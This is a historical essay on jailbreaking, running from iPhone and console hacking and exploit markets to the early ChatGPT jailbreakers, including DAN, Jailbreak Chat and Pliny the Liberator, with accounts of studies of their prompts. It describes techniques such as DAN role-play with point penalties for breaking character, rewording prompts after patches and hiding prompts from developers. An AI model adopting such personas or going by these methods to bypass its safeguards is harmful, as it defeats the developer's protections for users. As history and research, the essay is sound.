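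Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that payments would stop on 31 January in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". The project moved its reports to the code-hosting site GitHub, found that unsatisfactory and returned to HackerOne in March. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that by April the junk reports had gone and the project was getting more reports than before, and better ones.

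daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of that post, says that the volume had doubled and that about 15 or 16% of the reports described real flaws. That is slightly better than Hack the Pentagon managed with human authors, although the two projects may have counted differently. Nearly all the reports to curl showed signs of AI assistance. Ending the bounty may have driven off people who were only after money, but it can't be the whole explanation. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same thing. Better AI tools are the likelier common cause.

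Good reports bring a different burden, because somebody has to fix each flaw they describe. The curl project expected to publish close to 50 flaws in 2026, a record, but had no more people to fix them than before.

Larger organisations have had the same problem. In March 2026 Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some about flaws that the AI had invented and others about trivial ones. In October it temporarily stopped accepting reports of flaws in its own products through its open-source bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) says that invalid reports had overwhelmed the reviewers. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) points out that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for finding bugs. The two positions are compatible, because Google's engineers can check what their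 own AI finds before they pass it on, whereas a stranger who sends a report to a bounty leaves the checking to Google.

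## iPhone and console jailbreaking, 2007 to the present

Many security researchers published flaws so that companies would fix them, but people who jailbroke iPhones hoped Apple would leave flaws open because they relied on them to install software on their own phones. The first iPhone went on sale in the United States on 29 June 2007. It ran only the programs Apple had put on it and worked only on the network of AT&T, which had taken its name from the phone company the phreaks had opposed.

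### Where the word comes from

The iPhone's operating system belongs to the Unix family, which has a command called chroot that makes a single folder look like the whole disk. A program started this way cannot reach anything outside its folder, and Unix users say it is in a jail. The first iPhone jailed the process that received files from a computer, so owners could copy over music and photos but could not reach the rest of the system. An early guide to iPhone hacking from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes two more restrictions, both of which a jailbreak removed. Owners could not change the part of the storage that held the operating system, and the phone would not run programs stored in the part they could change.

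The word soon became a verb. A Way with Words' *jailbreak*, a dictionary entry from a radio programme about language, quotes a blog post of 8 October 2007 announcing that developers had "finally managed to jailbreak 1.1.1", Apple's latest software. Barrett (2008), in *Jailbreaking, unjailbreaking; PAQ*, told the American Dialect Society's mailing list that the word first referred to a program called Jailbreak and then to hacking an iPhone by any method. The program was probably named after the Unix term, since iPhone hackers were discussing a "jail exploit" in the summer of 2007. By that December, forum users were writing that the device wanted to be free, echoing the hacker slogan that information wants to be free.

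When people began using "jailbreak" for ChatGPT in late 2022, millions had already jailbroken a phone, so a chatbot user could pick up the word without ever having met a hacker. The word lost part of its meaning when applied to chatbots, because phone owners free a device that belongs to them. They risk "bricking" it (making it unusable), and Apple can usually close the flaw only if they install an update, which O'Reilly's guide advised readers not to rush to do. A chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so its user gets a forbidden answer but no control over the model, and the developer can change the model overnight without the user's consent. The iPhone jailbreakers' best argument was "It's my phone," which chatbot users can't say of the model unless they have downloaded an open one to their own machine. In this respect they are closer to the phreaks, who also explored a system that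 someone else owned and ran.

### The iPhone Dev Team and Cydia

In the summer of 2007 a group calling itself the iPhone Dev Team set out to make the iPhone work with any carrier, using only software. This is called unlocking, and it is separate from jailbreaking, though the team needed to do both. The team posted its progress on a public website, which had a status bar for six milestones and was updated eight times on 3 July.

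The team could write to the whole system by about 8 July. A member known as Nightwatch then led work on tools for building iPhone programs, which only Apple had at the time. Nightwatch got a first test program running that month, and the website asked readers to thank Nightwatch and three others by their handles. The team published full instructions for an unlock on 12 September. Apple released version 1.1.1 of its software on 27 September, and the team reset the status bar and started again. The blog post announcing a jailbreak of that version came 11 days later.

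The Dev Team published the source code of its unlocking program, anySIM. It had less reason for secrecy than game crackers, who hid their techniques from rival groups racing to crack the same game. The team was competing with Apple and could use outside help.

Jay Freeman (saurik) released Cydia on 28 February 2008, more than four months before Apple opened the App Store. Cydia let owners of jailbroken phones find and install software without typing commands. It is named after the genus of the codling moth, whose caterpillars eat apples. Most of the software was free, but Freeman later added a shop for paid programs and took a commission. His business depended on jailbreaks that other people made and usually gave away.

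### Hotz, Allegra and when to release

George Hotz, known as geohot, was 17 and living in New Jersey when he announced an iPhone unlock in August 2007. His method involved soldering, so few people could copy it. He traded one of his unlocked phones for a Nissan sports car and three new iPhones. In October 2009 he released blackra1n, a simple jailbreaking program, shortly after an Apple update.

Apple could study any jailbreak and fix the flaws it used in the next version of iOS. Jailbreakers therefore learned to release their tools just after an update, so that they would last longer. A team called the evad3rs released evasi0n on 4 February 2013, a week after iOS 6.1, and people downloaded it more than seven million times in four days. On 18 March, Apple fixed four of the six flaws that evasi0n used.

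Finders also tried not to use up two flaws when one would do. In 2010 another group, the Chronic Dev Team, planned to release a jailbreak called greenpois0n on 10 October. Hotz published his own, limera1n, the day before. Each used a different flaw in the start-up code built into the phone's chip. Apple could not change this code in phones it had already sold, but could correct it in later models. The Chronic Dev Team rebuilt greenpois0n around Hotz's flaw and released it on 12 October. It gave up some credit in the hope of saving its own flaw for a jailbreak of future phones that the whole scene could use. The hackers Meyer studied had kept phone numbers and passwords to themselves for a similar reason, but they were protecting access for a few friends.

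Nicholas Allegra, a student who called himself comex, wrote the best-known versions of JailbreakMe, which other people had first made in 2007. His versions, released in August 2010 and July 2011, let owners jailbreak a phone by opening a web page on it and swiping a finger. A criminal could have used the same flaws to take over the phone of anyone who visited a malicious page, so in 2011 Allegra offered a patch alongside the jailbreak. Only jailbroken phones had protection against that year's flaw until Apple released its own fix about nine days later.

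Allegra and Hotz earned their reputations by making jailbreaking easy for strangers, much as crackers had done with games. Some teams also found ways to earn money. In December 2013 the evad3rs bundled a Chinese app store with their next release under a commercial deal, and withdrew the store after users complained that it carried pirated software.

### Apple's patches, objections and job offer

Apple never sued the people who wrote the main iPhone jailbreaks, but it argued that they were breaking the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for one to cover phones. Apple objected that jailbreaking infringed its copyright and that people could use modified phones to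 disrupt mobile networks.

The Librarian granted the exemption on 26 July 2010. Owners could now legally jailbreak a phone to run software they had lawfully obtained, but Apple could still patch the flaws and refuse to repair jailbroken phones under warranty. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *No one ever went to jail for jailbreaking*, suggested that the ruling might matter less than it appeared to. It did remove a legal threat to owners, though, and AI researchers later sought a similar exemption for testing models.

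In August 2011, seven weeks after the last JailbreakMe release, Allegra announced he was joining Apple as an intern. He left in October 2012 and said he had forgotten to answer an email about staying on. His hiring may have kept him from publishing more jailbreaks, but it did little to stop others, who released evasi0n a few months after he left.

In 2016 Apple started a permanent bounty programme for people who reported flaws. It was invitation-only at first and opened to everyone about three years later. Apple reported in October 2025 that the public programme had paid more than $35 million to over 800 people, an average of roughly $44,000 each, though a few individual reports earned $500,000. Apple's guidelines conflict with the old habits of the jailbreaking scene. Anyone who publishes a flaw before it is fixed loses the whole reward, and only the first complete report of a flaw is rewarded.

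Some finders think Apple applies the second rule unfairly. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects complaints from several of them, including the app developers known as Mysk, who reported a flaw in October 2025. Apple fixed it the following March but refused payment, saying somebody else had reported it first. Mysk doubted this and said they would stop using the programme. They also recalled that Apple had dismissed an earlier report about apps reading the clipboard, then acted after they published a demonstration and the press covered it. Outsiders can't check whether the recent report was a duplicate, but the clipboard episode would give a finder good reason to prefer publicity.

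Apple also receives more security bug reports than it used to. Mendes (2026) writes in *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* that Apple capped submissions in June 2026 and made people who wanted to submit more request a larger quota, a milder step than curl's decision to stop paying for bug reports.

### Sony's lawsuit against Hotz

Sony originally let owners of its PlayStation 3 install Linux, a free operating system. After Hotz and others used Linux to attack the console's security, Sony removed the option in an April 2010 update. This angered people who had bought the console partly for that feature.

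A group called fail0verflow wanted to restore the PlayStation 3's ability to run Linux. In December 2010, at a hacker conference in Germany, its members showed that Sony had made a mistake in signing its software. The console ran only programs that carried a digital signature, which Sony produced with a secret key. Sony's signing method requires a new random number for every signature, but Sony had used the same one each time. Two signatures therefore gave two equations with the same two unknowns, the random number and the key, so anyone could solve them for the key.

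Hotz used related work to obtain a more fundamental key and published it in January 2011. Sony sued him on 11 January, along with two members of fail0verflow and up to 100 unnamed people. Its eight claims included computer fraud and copyright infringement. The phone exemption did not cover consoles. Sony and Hotz announced a settlement on 11 April, though the key stayed in circulation. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on hacking Sony's products.

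Early that April, people acting as Anonymous, a loose movement of online activists, flooded Sony's websites with traffic and said they were retaliating for the lawsuit. Later that month, intruders stole personal details from about 77 million PlayStation Network accounts, and Sony shut the network down for more than three weeks. Sony said the intruders had left a file containing an Anonymous slogan. Anonymous and Hotz both denied responsibility. The lawsuit provoked the flood of traffic, by the attackers' own account, but no such evidence links it to the theft. Personal data is worth stealing regardless of any lawsuit, and a file with a well-known slogan is easy to plant.

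Sony had more to lose from hackers than Apple did, and fewer ways to respond. Apple could patch most jailbreaks within weeks, but Sony could not easily replace a key that millions of consoles already trusted, and people could use that key to run pirated games as well as Linux. Suing Hotz did not make the key secret again, but given these differences, it is too simple to conclude that Apple handled hackers well and Sony handled them badly.

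Some console hackers worked for profit. Team Xecuter sold devices and software that let people play pirated games on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. US prosecutors charged two of its members, Gary Bowser and Max Louarn, in 2020, and a court later sentenced Bowser to 40 months in prison. Louarn had also been active in a group that combined software piracy with demo making, so at least one person carried skills and contacts from the cracking scene into console hacking.

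### The price of an iPhone exploit

In September 2015 Zerodium, which buys and resells unpatched flaws, offered $1 million for a way to hack iOS 9, according to Fortune (2015). It wanted an attack that worked through a web page, as Allegra's publicly released JailbreakMe had four years earlier, and set aside $3 million for up to three winners. One team succeeded, and MacRumors' *Browser-Based iOS 9.1/9.2 Jailbreak Wins $1M Bounty* (2015) reports that the jailbreak would go to Zerodium's customers.

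Zerodium then tripled its standing price from $500,000 to $1.5 million, Reisinger (2016) reported in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*. By January 2019 it was offering $2 million for a lasting attack that needed no action from the user, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*. In 2023 a Russian buyer, Operation Zero, advertised $20 million for tools to hack phones. 9to5Mac reported in 2024 that another broker, Crowdfense, was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, and noted that war and sanctions might have inflated the Russian price.

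Apple's own top reward is now $2 million. According to its list of bounty categories, Apple adds 50% for a flaw in test software and 100% for getting past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. Someone who did both could earn $5 million, or more if Apple added a further bonus.

These figures are advertised maximums, and few people collect them. Some buyers may pay more than they advertise, though. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive claimed that his rivals probably did. The top prices also don't apply to most public jailbreaks, which usually start with an app that the owner installs on purpose. Apple pays at most $500,000 for an attack that begins with an app and takes control of the core of the system, which is still a lot of money to give up for a few days of fame.

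### Why free jailbreaks became rare

In 2013, iPhone owners could jailbreak the latest software within a week of its release. For iOS 26, they had to wait 326 days, until Dopamine 3.0 came out in August 2026 (TechSpot, *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch*). According to iClarified's *Dopamine 3.0 Jailbreak Released* (2026), the tool works on iOS 26 only up to version 26.0.1, and only on devices with chips that Apple introduced in 2018 and 2019.

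People can still break into new iPhones. In October 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro at Hexacon, a conference in Paris. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) called it the first since iOS 9 to work on current hardware and survive a restart without help from a computer. Calif also jailbroke the iPhone Duo within hours of its launch, but GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026) notes that the firm had released no public tool. Hackers still race to be first and announce their jailbreaks publicly, but iPhone owners no longer get to use them.

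Finders began selling what they used to give away, but this seems to be only part of the explanation, because some kept publishing after prices rose. The Zerodium contest is a clear case of selling, and the rarity of tools like JailbreakMe is also consistent with it, since brokers pay most for attacks that work remotely. In September 2019, eight months after Zerodium raised its offer to $2 million, a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw that Apple could not patch in any iPhone from the 4S to the X. An attacker needed to hold the phone to use it, so it would have sold for far less than $2 million, though it would still have had some value.

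Public jailbreaks may have helped researchers find exploits to sell privately. In 2020 Zerodium received so many iPhone exploits that it stopped buying some kinds for two or three months. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said in SecurityWeek's *Increased Focus on iOS Hacking Leads to Drop in Exploit Prices* that public jailbreaks were probably helping researchers study the phone and find flaws faster. Buyers benefit from telling sellers that supply is plentiful, but other people in the trade also described a surplus. The free jailbreaks those researchers used existed only because some valuable flaws had not gone straight to brokers. Apple now lends approved researchers special iPhones for security work, so they need public jailbreaks less.

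Stronger security could explain both the high prices and the scarcity of free tools. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* took the 2019 increase as a sign that demand was growing and that iPhones were getting harder to break into. Apple also says its recent protections make iPhones harder to attack, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. An attacker now usually needs several flaws that work in sequence, so a hobbyist is less likely to find them all quickly or to give them away after months of work. If security drove both changes, free jailbreaks would have become rarer even without brokers.

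Many owners have also lost interest. The App Store removed the first big reason to jailbreak, and Apple gradually added features that had once required Cydia. Freeman closed Cydia's shop to new purchases in December 2018. In 2024, European Union rules forced Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones there, and Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs a jailbreak after this partial opening. O'Reilly's guide had predicted that hacking would continue because Apple would always leave out something important. Some people still want more than Apple allows, but with a smaller audience, someone who finds a flaw has less fame to weigh against a large payment.

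The private sale of flaws probably explains why one-tap web jailbreaks disappeared better than it explains the wider decline in jailbreaking. Nobody outside the trade knows how many flaws brokers have bought, so it is impossible to say how many would otherwise have become free tools. Apple's bounty also gives finders a reason to delay publishing. If they wait for the fix, they can take the money and the official credit and still release a jailbreak, though it will work only for people who have not updated their phones.

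## The first ChatGPT jailbreakers, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of that day people had found several ways around its refusals, which they shared in screenshots on Twitter. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collected the methods because nobody else seemed to have done so yet. iPhone owners had depended on a few experts to write jailbreaking tools, but anyone who saw one of these screenshots could retype the prompt and change it.

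On 4 December Willison turned jailbreaking into a game. Players had to begin with a set phrase that made ChatGPT more likely to refuse, then get it to list ideas for crimes. He called working out how to trick it "gloriously entertaining". Demo makers had also set themselves handicaps, such as the 64-kilobyte limit, to make their contests worth winning.

### "Do Anything Now"

The most famous early jailbreak came from a 22-year-old engineering student who used the handle walkerspider on Reddit and gave reporters only his first name, Walker. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), he began testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it. On a Reddit forum, he saw people getting it to imitate a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl". Others were making deliberately evil versions, but Walker wanted a neutral one. *Breaking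 ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that he spent about an hour and a half on a prompt asking the chatbot to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character with no obligation to follow OpenAI's rules.

DAN blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's murder and predicted, to the minute, when machines would escape human control. It also gave disturbing answers about Hitler and torture. Walker's post rose to the top of the forum, and other users began making their own versions of DAN.

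Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* dates Walker's screenshot to 14 December. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits another user, Seabout, with the first instructions for creating DAN, posted the next day. Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* calls DAN the earliest known jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT models. That can't be right, because people had broken ChatGPT's safeguards two weeks earlier.

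Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI had intervened, but the company declined to discuss DAN with The Washington Post. Reddit users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. In February 2023 a user called SessionGloomy released DAN 5.0, which went viral. It turned the role-play into a game where the chatbot lost points for stepping out of character.

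SessionGloomy gave several reasons for making jailbreaks. He told Getahun that it was a fun task and that he wanted to see how popular his post would be "in comparison to the other DAN makers posts". He told Pero, in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, that jailbreaking was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship". He also said that he made a later version, DAN Heavy, partly to "join the leagues" of DAN creators, when nobody had released a new version for a while. He may well have disliked the censorship, but the timing of DAN Heavy suggests that he made it more to compete than to protest.

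The version numbers, a custom from ordinary software, let each maker put out their own release. Some releases added little. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts and noticed that many DAN variants differed only in the character's name and worked about equally well. Game crackers would have despised this as something like recracking, though a new release that kept the name DAN at least referred to the earlier ones.

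The DAN makers who spoke to Getahun agreed that a chatbot should have some filters but thought OpenAI's were too strict. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, wanted the company to be responsible for its model. He also saw a "fun side" to breaking the rules, especially for people who work in cyber security.

### Jailbreak Chat and a job at Anthropic

In early 2023 Alex Albert (not the historian of game cracking), a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat. He was the student who had told Metz that a successful jailbreak felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. The site collected his own prompts and others from Reddit and elsewhere, and visitors could add more and vote on how well each one worked. Albert also started a newsletter, *The Prompt Report*, which soon had several thousand followers.

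OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Albert jailbroke it within about a day. He told VentureBeat (*Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*) that people were exaggerating the dangers of current models. He was more worried that AI companies were deciding their models' values in private, and he wanted a public debate. Defenders of full disclosure on Bugtraq had also appealed to the public interest, but they usually wanted a company to fix a particular flaw. Albert's argument would have applied even if OpenAI had blocked every prompt on his site.

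At least one jailbreaker, a student named Kumar, privately emailed OpenAI about the workarounds he had found. Tech Monitor reports that he heard nothing until his prompts had spread on Reddit and Twitter. When he tried his technique again on GPT-4, it still worked, though the answers were somewhat less toxic, which he took as a sign that OpenAI's staff were working hard. Security researchers in the 1990s had similarly complained that companies acted only when embarrassed. But one late reply is weak evidence that OpenAI had such a policy, and ChatGPT had become enormously popular in a few weeks, which may also explain the delay.

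OpenAI was paying attention to jailbreaks. In March 2023 Willison quoted an account of its adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacked another and OpenAI added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Greg Brockman, the company's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but might warn, suspend or ban anyone who persistently broke its rules. Sean McGregor, who founded an organisation that records AI incidents, told Getahun that users' queries were helping OpenAI build its guardrails. If so, users were doing for free the kind of work that other companies paid bug hunters to do.

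Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023. Albert (2023) announced on 30 June, in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer*, that he had graduated, changed his career plans and started work at Anthropic as a "resident prompt engineer". According to his AI Engineer speaker profile, he joined that month and now leads Claude Relations, which helps outside developers build products with the company's models.

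Apple had hired Allegra after he broke into its phones, whereas Albert, who was best known for jailbreaking OpenAI's models, went to work for one of OpenAI's competitors. His reputation presumably helped, but he also had a computer science degree, so his case doesn't show that jailbreaking alone could get someone a job.

### The people behind the prompts

Inie and colleagues held their 28 interviews by video in December 2022 and January 2023, while the first versions of DAN were circulating. They looked for interviewees on Twitter and in the busiest Slack and Discord groups, and stopped when new interviews added little. They also invited interviewees to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing.

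Besides the artist and the cannabis farm worker, the interviewees included professors, machine learning engineers, a startup founder and someone unemployed. Some worked for Microsoft, Google or the AI company Scale AI. Half had postgraduate degrees, including eight with doctorates, and two had finished only high school. Many were therefore older and better established than the teenagers on the hacker boards, and had more to lose from a scandal. The DAN makers on Reddit seem to have been younger, and one of the jailbreakers in Pero's article was 16.

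Most of the interviewees jailbroke models out of curiosity or for fun, in their own time. Those who weren't professionals typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One described falling into "a trance state of trial and error" for an hour or two over something he had not meant to try. Another got friends and family to make a game of getting the model to misbehave. A former improvisational comedian said that publishing a result and replying to people's reactions was part of the play.

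Many also wanted to prevent harm. They worried about misinformation, automated hacking and businesses building products on models anyone could manipulate. Several cared less about the racist or obscene answers that attracted most of the press coverage. One pointed out that a rude reply matters little if only the person who asked for it sees it.

Interviewees mentioned social credit when the researchers asked directly about outside rewards, so it is unclear how many would have mentioned it unprompted. A few had professional reasons. "I want somebody to hire me to do this," said one, who called it a banal answer. Another worked on language technology and thought he had to understand the new models quickly to stay employable. Some already had jobs attacking models. A member of one professional team recalled that the team had started with an academic framework, then gone back to "what literally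 every Twitter user has been doing".

Companies learned from hobbyists within weeks, without a contract or a bounty. The hobbyists also shared what they knew freely with each other. One interviewee thought the whole activity involved perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, who traded ideas in group chats and built on them as improvisers do. Interviewees were careful not to take credit for other people's ideas, although most had no system for recording even their own prompts. Professional red teamers from different employers also had an invitation-only Slack group.

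The names people gave the activity suggest a closer connection to computer security than the most popular one, "prompt engineering", does on its own. Six people used that name, but five terms that were familiar in security or came from it were used 15 times in total: hacking, jailbreaking, red teaming (four people), prompt injection (four) and exploitation (two). One person could use several terms. Prompt injection, for instance, is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Three people called the activity gaming, and at least 18 other names came up. The people who spoke of spells and demons were partly joking. One liked the language because it reminded him that he didn't understand the models and shouldn't believe his own hype.

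Many interviewees had seen methods stop working from one week to the next, but they were confident that new ones would replace them. When asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, one said he was struggling to remember a failed attempt. Their confidence was reasonable in January 2023, before developers added more layers of defence.

All of this is self-reported, and interviewees were unlikely to admit to a crime on a recorded video call. One of the three researchers who analysed the transcripts had also been interviewed, which gave the team inside knowledge but made its analysis less independent.

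At least 24 of the 28 interviewees were men. The researchers approached 12 people who were not men, and only four agreed to be interviewed. The researchers suggest that women may be less interested in tinkering with technology, but those eight refusals account for some of the imbalance. Jordan and Taylor had also found very few women among the hackers of the 1990s. When Yu and colleagues later recruited people for a paid jailbreaking experiment, 42 of the 92 were women, so the lack of women in the interviews is poor evidence that women were unable or unwilling to jailbreak a chatbot.

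### A year of prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide a count of shared jailbreaks, which interviews can't. They searched 14 sources between December 2022 and December 2023: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Of the 15,140 prompts they found, 1,405 were jailbreaks, according to the people who had posted or collected them. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

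Of the 803 accounts that shared the jailbreaks, 632 shared only one, while 28 produced and refined prompts for more than 100 days and averaged nine each. Contributions to bug bounties are similarly uneven. The most active account belonged to a Discord user who shared 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023, starting with GPT-3.5 and moving to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as they appeared.

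Shen and colleagues also describe 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. Most had fewer than nine prompts, and these involved an average of two accounts and lasted an average of 42 days. The larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suspect that people copied and adapted the prompts that worked and soon forgot the rest. The original DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread of the large clusters, and they stopped spreading after October 2023.

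Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks each month appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three-quarters came from websites such as FlowGPT, where people publish prompts of all kinds. A newcomer no longer had to join a forum or meet other jailbreakers to find one. Phreaking had changed in a similar way when visitors to Al Bell's conventions could copy the tones onto a cassette.

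Users of one family of jailbreak prompts, which the researchers named "Anarchy", asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. The prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The openness that Inie and colleagues found in January was therefore not universal by the end of the year. Meyer's hackers kept telephone numbers to themselves for the same reason, but the two groups could have arrived at the practice independently, because a method lasts longer if the system's owner doesn't know about it.

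OpenAI's defences improved over the same period. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the prompts on forbidden questions. Thirty-seven succeeded more than 80% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, while 39 succeeded less than 10% of the time on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT. Rewording the strongest prompts restored much of their effect. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but OpenAI had not acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper.

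These figures describe accounts and prompts, and one person can have several accounts. They also miss the beginning, since the first copy of DAN in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after Walker's post. Private chats and Twitter posts are mostly absent, so the dozen or so people one interviewee considered the whole scene may hardly appear.

The two research teams also disagreed about intent, which neither measured. Shen and colleagues called the people who posted jailbreaks "adversaries" and referred to "malicious" accounts, using the word as broadly as Donn Parker had earlier in "malicious hacker". Inie and colleagues made the absence of malice part of their definition.

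### Could beginners do it?

Yu and colleagues recruited their 92 participants through social media and word of mouth and paid each a $15 gift card. All had used ChatGPT before. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or below out of ten, and the researchers classed them as novices and the rest as experts. They asked everyone to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples.

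Most of the novices, 39 of 46, started by asking for the story directly, as did 11 of the experts. ChatGPT refused all of them. Many novices went on to find a method that worked, but some never did. Experts got detailed answers more often and were more likely to succeed in several different ways. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

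Experts and novices also got their ideas from different places. Nearly all the experts imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, and some reused names such as DAN. Novices reinvented several of the familiar approaches and came up with a kind of cover story absent from the researchers' collection of prompts. Everyone who tried it succeeded at least once. Novices' prompts were also more varied than the experts', possibly because novices knew fewer examples.

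This experiment is good evidence that people could invent jailbreaks without learning them from others. It provides little evidence of why they would want to, because the researchers chose the task and paid for it. Asking for a fake news story is also milder than asking for instructions for a weapon, and GPT-3.5 is obsolete. The experiment doesn't show how a beginner would do against the classifiers that developers have added since.

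### What the jailbreakers took from hackers

The first ChatGPT jailbreakers learned mostly from one another. Walker got his idea from people on Reddit who had been using ChatGPT for less than three weeks, and the makers of the later DANs got theirs from him. Inie and colleagues compare their interviewees with the person who wrote a 1988 internet worm, iPhone jailbreakers and people who cracked games for fun, but the interviewees they quote were more likely to mention magic, games or comedy.

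A few people, including the penetration tester in the interviews, brought experience from older kinds of hacking. Terms such as "injection" and "red teaming" also came from security. These connections explain part of the vocabulary and perhaps why some people thought to look for flaws, but they don't explain the hundreds of accounts that posted a single prompt.

The prompts may contain traces of an older culture. In *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, the Lithuanian scholar Saulius Keturakis reads a selection of them as a critic would read short stories. Many follow the same plot, in which a company has imprisoned a free and helpful being and the user comes to release it. In one prompt, the being is named Khajiit, after a race of cat people in the *Elder Scrolls* video games. Keturakis finds the plot ironic because the freed character must now obey the user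 in everything and so passes "from one slavery to another".

iPhone jailbreakers had talked about devices that wanted to be free, so the story could have come from them. But novels and films about enslaved machines tell it too, and a chatbot that speaks in the first person fits the part better than a telephone does. The name Khajiit points to gaming. Keturakis thinks the author picked it deliberately, because a model would have seen a great deal of text about such a popular game. That is possible, but the article offers no testimony from the author, who may just have liked the game.

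Keturakis also writes that the largest group of people who use jailbreaks do so because defying the default settings is fun. He cites another work for this but gives no figures, and a close reading of prompts can't establish what most of their users wanted. Keturakis submitted the article in 2024, though it appeared in 2026, and the prompts it discusses come from ChatGPT's early period. Like the other studies of these years, it is evidence about the first jailbreakers and may not describe those who attack today's models.

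The clearest personal link to earlier hacking was at OpenAI. In a podcast interview quoted by Pero, Sam Altman said he had worked on jailbreaking an iPhone "when I was a kid", though he was 22 when the first iPhone went on sale, and now found it "very strange to be on the other side of that". He thought people jailbroke ChatGPT because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them enough control over it, and he expected the need to shrink as the company did so. Apple had reduced demand for iPhone jailbreaks in this way by adding features that once required Cydia. More control might have satisfied Blunk, who found the filters too restrictive, but it would have done less for the people playing Willison's game, who needed the model to refuse.

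## Pliny the Liberator and the jailbreakers who perform in public

Pliny the Liberator began jailbreaking language models and posting the results on X in 2023, the year the DAN prompts stopped spreading, and later jailbroke GPT-4o within hours of its release. Pliny is now the best-known jailbreaker, and in 2025 *Time* magazine put them on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. They still use only the pseudonym, and their voice was disguised when they appeared on a podcast in December 2025.

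Pliny the Liberator took the handle from Pliny the Elder, the Roman admiral and naturalist who died after sailing towards the eruption of Vesuvius. The jailbreaker told VentureBeat that they admired his curiosity and bravery, and that a beer named after him was one of their favourites.

Exactly when Pliny started is unclear. In the VentureBeat interview, which followed the GPT-4o jailbreak of May 2024, Pliny said they had been jailbreaking for about nine months, or since roughly August 2023. But the same article dates their Discord group, BASI PROMPT1NG, to May 2023. The group may have begun with other kinds of prompt writing. However, Pliny also recalled that the first members dared each other to leak custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, which OpenAI didn't introduce until November 2023.

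### Announcing a jailbreak

Pliny's announcements follow a fixed form that declares the company "PWNED" and the model "LIBERATED". "Pwned" is a deliberate misspelling of "owned" that hackers and gamers use for a humiliating defeat. The word has no technical purpose, so Pliny almost certainly borrowed it, but could have picked it up from online games without meeting a hacker.

Pliny signs the prompts as well as the posts. The GPT-4o prompt included the name Pliny in a decorative dividing line, so people who copied the prompt also copied the signature. Game crackers had put their names on title screens for the same reason. Pliny has said that developers trained their models on these published prompts, and that the divider then started appearing in WhatsApp messages unrelated to jailbreaking.

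The posts usually come soon after a model's release. TWiT's *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025), the programme notes for another interview with Pliny, says that every major model gets jailbroken within days. That is promotional copy, but Slashdot's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' For Enterprise* reports that the security firm NeuralTrust broke GPT-5 in 24 hours, after taking two days to break Grok-4. NeuralTrust has a commercial reason to announce such results, because they advertise its services. Other individuals have publicised their jailbreaks through the press. GZERO reported that a hacker calling himself Amadon got ChatGPT to explain how to make explosives, although the chatbot refused when GZERO asked it directly.

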